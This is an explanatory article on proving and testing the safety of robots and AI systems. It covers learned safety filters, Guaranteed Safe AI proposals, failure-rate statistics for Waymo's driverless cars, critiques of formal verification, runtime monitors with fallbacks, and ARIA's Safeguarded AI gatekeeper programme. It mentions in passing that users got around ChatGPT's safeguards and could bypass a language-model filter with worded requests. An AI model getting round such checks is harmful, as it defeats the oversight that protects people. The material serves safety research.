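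A real robot arm had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping it or turning it over. Seo and Bajcsy covered the spatula with different kinds of tape to vary the friction. They report that LUCID, used as a safety filter, reduced failures from 44% to 13%. They also used it to choose between eight movements proposed by a large robot model, and the success rate rose from 35% to 70%. This comparison used 20 trials per method. If both methods were equally good, a lead at least this large would appear about 3% of the time.

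LUCID can't replace a missing sensor. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge that it can't recover outcomes the world model never learned to represent. Their mathematical analysis also assumes that the latent state contains everything needed to predict what comes next. The camera-only wax model doesn't meet this assumption, so an adversary inside it probably couldn't simulate overheating correctly. The statistical guarantee covers only situations like those in the calibration recordings, and the adversary moves away from them by design.

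### Can safety be a list of forbidden states?

Someone had to define failure for each of these filters, such as wax above 72 °C or more than five spilled grains. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that this approach won't be enough for robots that can do almost any household task. Bajcsy co-wrote this paper and both studies of robot arms, so the argument and the experiments don't come from independent groups.

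Robotics has traditionally treated safety as avoiding certain physical states, such as collisions, falls and excessive force. Sinha and colleagues point to hazards that don't fit this description. A robot shouldn't serve peanuts to someone with an allergy, give a whole blueberry to a one-year-old, or mix bleach with ammonia when asked to clean the kitchen. Giving the same blueberry to an adult with the same movement is harmless. They consider it infeasible to list all such rules, and extremely difficult to define a state that includes everything the rules depend on.

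The harm may also come long after the mistake. A blanket left on a heater might start a fire an hour later, but the rice filter simulated only about a second of movement. Some hazards are also estimation gaps. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a robot that can't detect spoiled milk because it can't smell. A camera can't show an allergy either, so the robot has to ask about allergies or remember what someone told it.

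LUCID relies on recognising unfamiliar situations to keep its adversary plausible, and general-purpose robots also make this harder. Many of them use models trained on internet data that the robots' designers often can't inspect. Sinha and colleagues ask what it would even mean for a situation to lie outside such a training set.

In principle, forbidden states can cover these examples too. If the state includes who is present, what they are allergic to and what the robot did earlier, "peanuts served to an allergic person" is a forbidden state like any other. Sinha and colleagues' objection is practical, because nobody knows how to write down that state or the full list of forbidden states. Kim and colleagues avoided writing the forbidden set by hand by learning it from examples, but their rice model needed 650 recordings for a single hazard.

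Engineers also have good reason to keep their short lists. Sinha and colleagues accept that established methods give strong assurances about physical safety and already work on cars, drones and legged robots. They know of no equivalent for rules that depend on meaning, and they leave open whether one set of methods could cover both. A filter based on a language model might recognise that bleach and ammonia are dangerous together, but it can make mistakes, and a malicious user may be able to bypass its rules with a carefully worded request. A fixed limit on the arm's speed or force doesn't depend on what anyone says to the robot, and it reduces the harm from some mistakes that nobody thought to list.

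A designer can also list what the robot may do instead of what it may not. A robot that handles only sealed containers can't mix cleaning products, even if nobody has told it that the mixture is poisonous. But it also can't cook, so it is much less useful than a general-purpose robot.

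## Proposals to prove that a machine acting in the world is safe

A safety filter trained on recordings, like the ones for hot wax and hidden rice, comes with statistical evidence that it works in similar situations. Some researchers want stronger assurance for powerful AI systems. They propose that such a system should come with a mathematical proof that it will do no harm, or that the chance of harm is below a stated limit. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of these proposals, which share three parts:

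- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that people will accept;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that others can check.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider testing alone too weak because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day. The researchers also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers understood the theory better.

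### A proof for a simple robot

Suppose a warehouse robot follows a line on the floor and must stay within 50 cm of it. Every second, its controller removes a fifth of the robot's distance from the line, while slips and bumps push the robot sideways by up to 10 cm. With x for the distance from the line in centimetres and w for the push, the world model is

x′ = 0.8x + w, where w is between −10 and 10.

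The specification is that x stays between −50 and 50. If the robot is within 50 cm of the line now, it is at most 0.8 × 50 + 10 = 50 cm away a second later. The same argument applies to every later second, so a robot that starts within 50 cm of the line never leaves the permitted strip.

This proof covers every sequence of pushes, including those that nobody has tested, and it doesn't require a forecast of the robot's path. Proofs for real machines are much harder to find, especially if a neural network controls the machine. But checking a proof often takes far less computation than finding one, so engineers could let an AI system search for proofs and trust only the small program that checks them.

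The world model is usually the hardest part. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building one from level 0, which has no model, to level 5. Level 1 is a simulator learned from data whose workings nobody can inspect, like the kitchen robot's. At level 3, human experts have checked every part of a model of causes and probabilities. At level 4, someone has proved that the model is a valid simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. A warehouse robot can't meet that standard, because the floor collapses in some possible worlds.

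In 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the stronger claim that provable safety is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). Dalrymple and colleagues cite their work for the idea of basing world models on fundamental physics, and call this idea very ambitious because it would take immense amounts of computing. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark adds that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them.

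### What the proof leaves out

A proof of this kind is a conditional guarantee, which holds only if the world behaves as the model allows. Call that condition M, and suppose the proof shows that harm then has a probability of at most e. The total probability of harm is

P(harm) = P(harm | M) × P(M) + P(harm | not M) × P(not M) ≤ e + P(not M).

For the warehouse robot, e is zero, so all the risk comes from P(not M), the chance that a push exceeds 10 cm or the controller fails to work as described. No proof from the model can establish P(not M), so engineers have to estimate it from evidence. It often matters more than e. For a system where P(not M) is one in a thousand, a better proof that cuts e from one in a million to one in a billion barely changes the total risk.

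Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how such errors add up. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proven specification holds for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The warehouse robot takes 28,800 one-second steps in an eight-hour shift. If ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a whole shift is only 97.2%. To raise it to 99.99%, engineers would have to show that ε is below about one in 290 million. The true risk may be lower, because an unexpectedly hard push does no harm if the robot is close to the line.

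### Models with many possible worlds

The warehouse model describes a set of possible worlds, one for each sequence of pushes up to 10 cm, and assigns no probabilities to the pushes. The proof holds in all of these worlds. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the same approach for people, who are too complex to model both accurately and intelligibly. The model would specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to check every one. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety applies this approach to hidden pedestrians by assuming a maximum running speed.

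A larger set makes it less likely that something will happen outside the model, but the machine has to be more cautious. If the largest push is w, the warehouse robot needs a clear strip of 5w on each side of the line, because 0.8 × 5w + w = 5w. Allowing for pushes of 20 cm takes 1 m on each side, and allowing for 40 cm takes 2 m, which is more space than many warehouses have available. A controller that removed half the distance each second would need only 2w, so better engineering can reduce the space needed.

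Imprecise probability models use a range of probabilities, which makes them less specific than a single probability but more specific than a bare list of possibilities. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) includes such models among the goals of a British research programme that she directs. They are intended to handle Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody has good grounds for choosing one probability.

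Suppose a robot at a doorway knows only that going through without waiting leads to a bump between 1% and 10% of the time. Waiting takes 10 seconds, and a bump is as bad as losing 300 seconds. Going is better if the chance of a bump is below 10/300, or 3.3%. A robot that relies on a best guess of 2% will go, but one that plans for the worst case, 10%, will wait. If the true figure is 2%, waiting wastes an average of 4 seconds per doorway. If it is 10%, going is worse than waiting by an average of 20 seconds.

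The range also widens over a longer plan. For five doorways, the chance of at least one bump is between 5% and 41%. Evidence can narrow the range, but a robot that always waits will never collect it, so its designers have to get it from supervised trials or other robots.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−pn) when p is small. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound on p by setting this chance to 5%. This gives pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so

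p ≤ 3/n.

For example, after 100 trial crossings of the doorway without a bump, the upper bound on the robot's chance of a bump is about 3%, and even the cautious robot may go.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that if a car drives a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That record gives only 63% confidence in this bound, because 1 − exp(−1) = 0.63. The 95% confidence bound is about three failures per million miles.

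Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, apply the same reasoning to deaths on the road. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are at least as safe, they would have to drive

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without causing or being involved in a single death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if it matched the human rate, because the researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before they put the cars into service.

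Engineers can sometimes support a claim of a lower failure rate by testing parts separately. If two sensors each miss a pedestrian once in 1,000 times, and their errors are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million times. But if 1% of each sensor's misses happen in fog that blinds both, both miss about 11 times in a million. Evidence that the errors are independent therefore matters as much as evidence of each sensor's error rate.

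World models offer a similar advantage, because engineers can test an assumption without waiting for an accident. In the warehouse, 1,000 robots working one shift a day could record every push. After 30 days without a push above 10 cm, the data would support the limit of one in 290 million per second. This works only if the seconds are independent and the coming months resemble that one, and a single change to the floor could make them differ.

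### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's test requires. The test also requires that nobody died over that distance. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. The comparisons it does publish cover only city streets, whereas the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles used in the test covers all American roads.

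The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. This implies about 3 crashes instead of 58. Chance could have made the count too low, but the 95% upper bound on the rate is still only about 0.03 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

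An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), found a smaller but still large difference over an earlier period. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police, with 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers couldn't calculate rates for other companies because those companies don't publish their mileage.

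The results vary between cities, and the two sources rank the cities differently. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. In Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, San Francisco shows the largest reduction, at 90%. The two studies cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts its human rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive.

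A city with no serious crashes may still have too few miles to prove much. The 3/n rule gives these limits for the three places where Waymo reports none:

| City | Miles driven (millions) | 95% upper bound on serious crashes per million miles | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Atlanta, cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 15% chance of matching Waymo's clean record. Waymo's results in other cities make it unlikely that its cars are that dangerous in Atlanta, but this inference assumes that what keeps the cars safe elsewhere also works there. The published results contain little evidence about snow, for example, because Waymo's main cities get almost none.

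Changing the software raises the same problem. Waymo combines crashes from all its releases, because dividing the miles would make each comparison weaker. This is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but a new release can introduce a fault that earlier miles can't reveal, as the one in August 2025 did with school buses. If the fleet drives five million miles a week, a new release judged only on its own record would need the following times to match human drivers at 95% confidence:

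| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with none | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1 day |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 3 weeks |
| Death (all US roads, 2013) | 0.011 | 275 million | 55 weeks |

A company that updates its software every few weeks would never finish testing one version before releasing the next. It has to argue that the new version keeps what made the old one safe, using simulations, tests of individual functions and, where possible, proofs. Evidence from earlier years could also weaken even if the software stayed the same, because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

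### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that researchers who advocate proofs have mostly dismissed limits that working engineers know well. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules from which a program could derive what will happen. Even if they did, it would be hard to measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world.

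Both objections are serious for models built from fundamental physics. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's theories are accurate enough in the conditions where AI systems operate, but acknowledge that perfect physics wouldn't be enough. For instance, a molecule's toxicity also depends on the state of human cells, which someone has to infer from data. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the knowledge of biology needed for one such proposal to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

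The objections are weaker against a coarse model that errs on the side of caution. For example, nobody can predict where a pinball will be after 30 bounces, but an engineer can prove that it can't break the glass above it using only an upper limit on the ball's speed and a lower limit on the strength of the glass. The proof covers every starting position, so the engineer doesn't need to know the exact one.

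This works because every path the ball can take is harmless. If a coarse model can't distinguish a harmless action from a dangerous one, the machine has to avoid both. For example, a machine whose model can't distinguish toxic molecules from safe ones would have to reject every new drug. In such cases, Dickson's objections still apply, but they limit what the machine can do instead of making the proof false.

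Dalrymple and colleagues have two further replies to the claim that the world is too complex to model. One is that many of the AI systems people fear could carry out complicated plans reliably, so if those systems are possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be too. This argument is weaker than it looks, because an AI system needs to find only one plan that works, perhaps correcting it along the way, while a safety proof has to cover every action the system might take. People might also be unable to check the model inside the AI. And the argument doesn't help with a robotaxi, which can kill someone without any complicated plan.

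Their other reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This partly answers a more basic objection, that no proof can confirm its own premises. That objection applies even to the warehouse robot, whose proof can't rule out a collision with a forklift. Engineers can use a list of explicit assumptions to decide what to measure, but the measurements provide only statistical evidence. Tegmark's comparison with drugs illustrates this, because regulators learn how often a drug causes harm from trials on people, not from a proof.

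The objections therefore matter least for narrow systems whose designers control most of the surroundings. A warehouse operator, for example, can level the floor, keep people out and record every push. The objections matter most for the claim that proofs could make a general-purpose AI safe anywhere, because its designers can't list all the surroundings it might encounter, let alone control them.

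In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agrees with most of Dickson's specific points but draws different conclusions. He expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems that are much better at mathematics. Better mathematics would make proofs easier to find, but physical quantities such as the friction of a floor would still have to be measured. Omohundro also wants makers of self-driving cars to provide machine-checkable certificates of safety, based on formal models of every level from the software to society. Such certificates would be easiest to believe for software and chips, where the rules are known, and hardest for people's behaviour.

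### Monitors and fallbacks

A designer can reduce the harm from a false assumption by having the machine check its assumptions while it runs. Ammann describes a monitor that compares new observations with the world model. In a complete design, a main controller does the normal work, and a backup controller takes over when the monitor finds a problem. Engineers try to prove that the combination is safe.

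The warehouse robot can calculate each push from its position before and after. Suppose that whenever a push exceeds 10 cm, the robot stops safely before another arrives. At the edge of its normal range, 50 cm from the line, a push of 20 cm would take it to 0.8 × 50 + 20 = 60 cm. A clear strip of 60 cm on each side is therefore enough for one such push. Without a monitor, the robot would need 1 m to allow for any number of them.

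If the monitor and fallback together prevent harm in a share m of the cases where the model fails, the bound becomes

P(harm) ≤ e + (1 − m) × P(not M).

If m is 99%, the second term falls by a factor of 100. But engineers also need evidence for m. By the 3/n rule, to show that the system misses no more than 1% of violations, they must stage about 300 violations without a miss, and they can stage only the kinds they have thought of.

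Some violations also happen too fast for a monitor to respond, or can't be detected. A monitor can detect that a road is becoming slippery and slow the car in time, but if a child runs out faster than the model allows, the monitor may detect this only when the car can no longer stop. If a kitchen robot has only a colour camera, a monitor using the same images can't reliably tell that the wax is too hot.

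False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If each of 3,000 robotaxis checks its assumptions ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, the fleet will have 108 false alarms an hour. That is too many to stop a car in traffic for each one, so doubtful cases need a milder response, such as slowing down.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), was meant to be the largest test of these ideas. Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original plan, published in 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. An AI "gatekeeper" would check other systems before they could act. In April 2025, nine British teams began work on methods for such applications, according to the University of Oxford's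 *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

The programme has since moved away from physical systems. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said he had cancelled a plan to spend £18 million on specialised machine learning. General AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary abilities without it. The money went to tools that help AI systems write and check proofs.

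ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority, but let existing projects finish. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. In her revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives another reason for the shift to cybersecurity, which is that governments had become less likely to agree in time to require gatekeepers. Neither she nor Dalrymple attributes the shift to the difficulty of modelling the physical world.

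By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* had listed eight new cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. They will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. ARIA also plans to have a separate team attack each verified system in its continuing cybersecurity programme. Safeguarded AI's pages do not describe any robot, vehicle or other physical machine that it has shown to be safe. The closest example is a project on pharmaceutical supply chains, whose researchers have interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the chains.

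Ammann's example of proofs that worked in practice is HACMS, an earlier programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Its researchers used formally verified software on several machines, including a helicopter with people on board, and the verified components withstood sustained attempts to hack them. This is strong evidence that proofs can work for software, whose rules people write, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove how a helicopter will behave in a storm.

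Ammann still hopes to return to physical systems as the tools improve, and lists robots working among people as one possible use. Safeguarded AI is due to end in late 2027. She has not yet decided whether to invite more proposals for applications before then.
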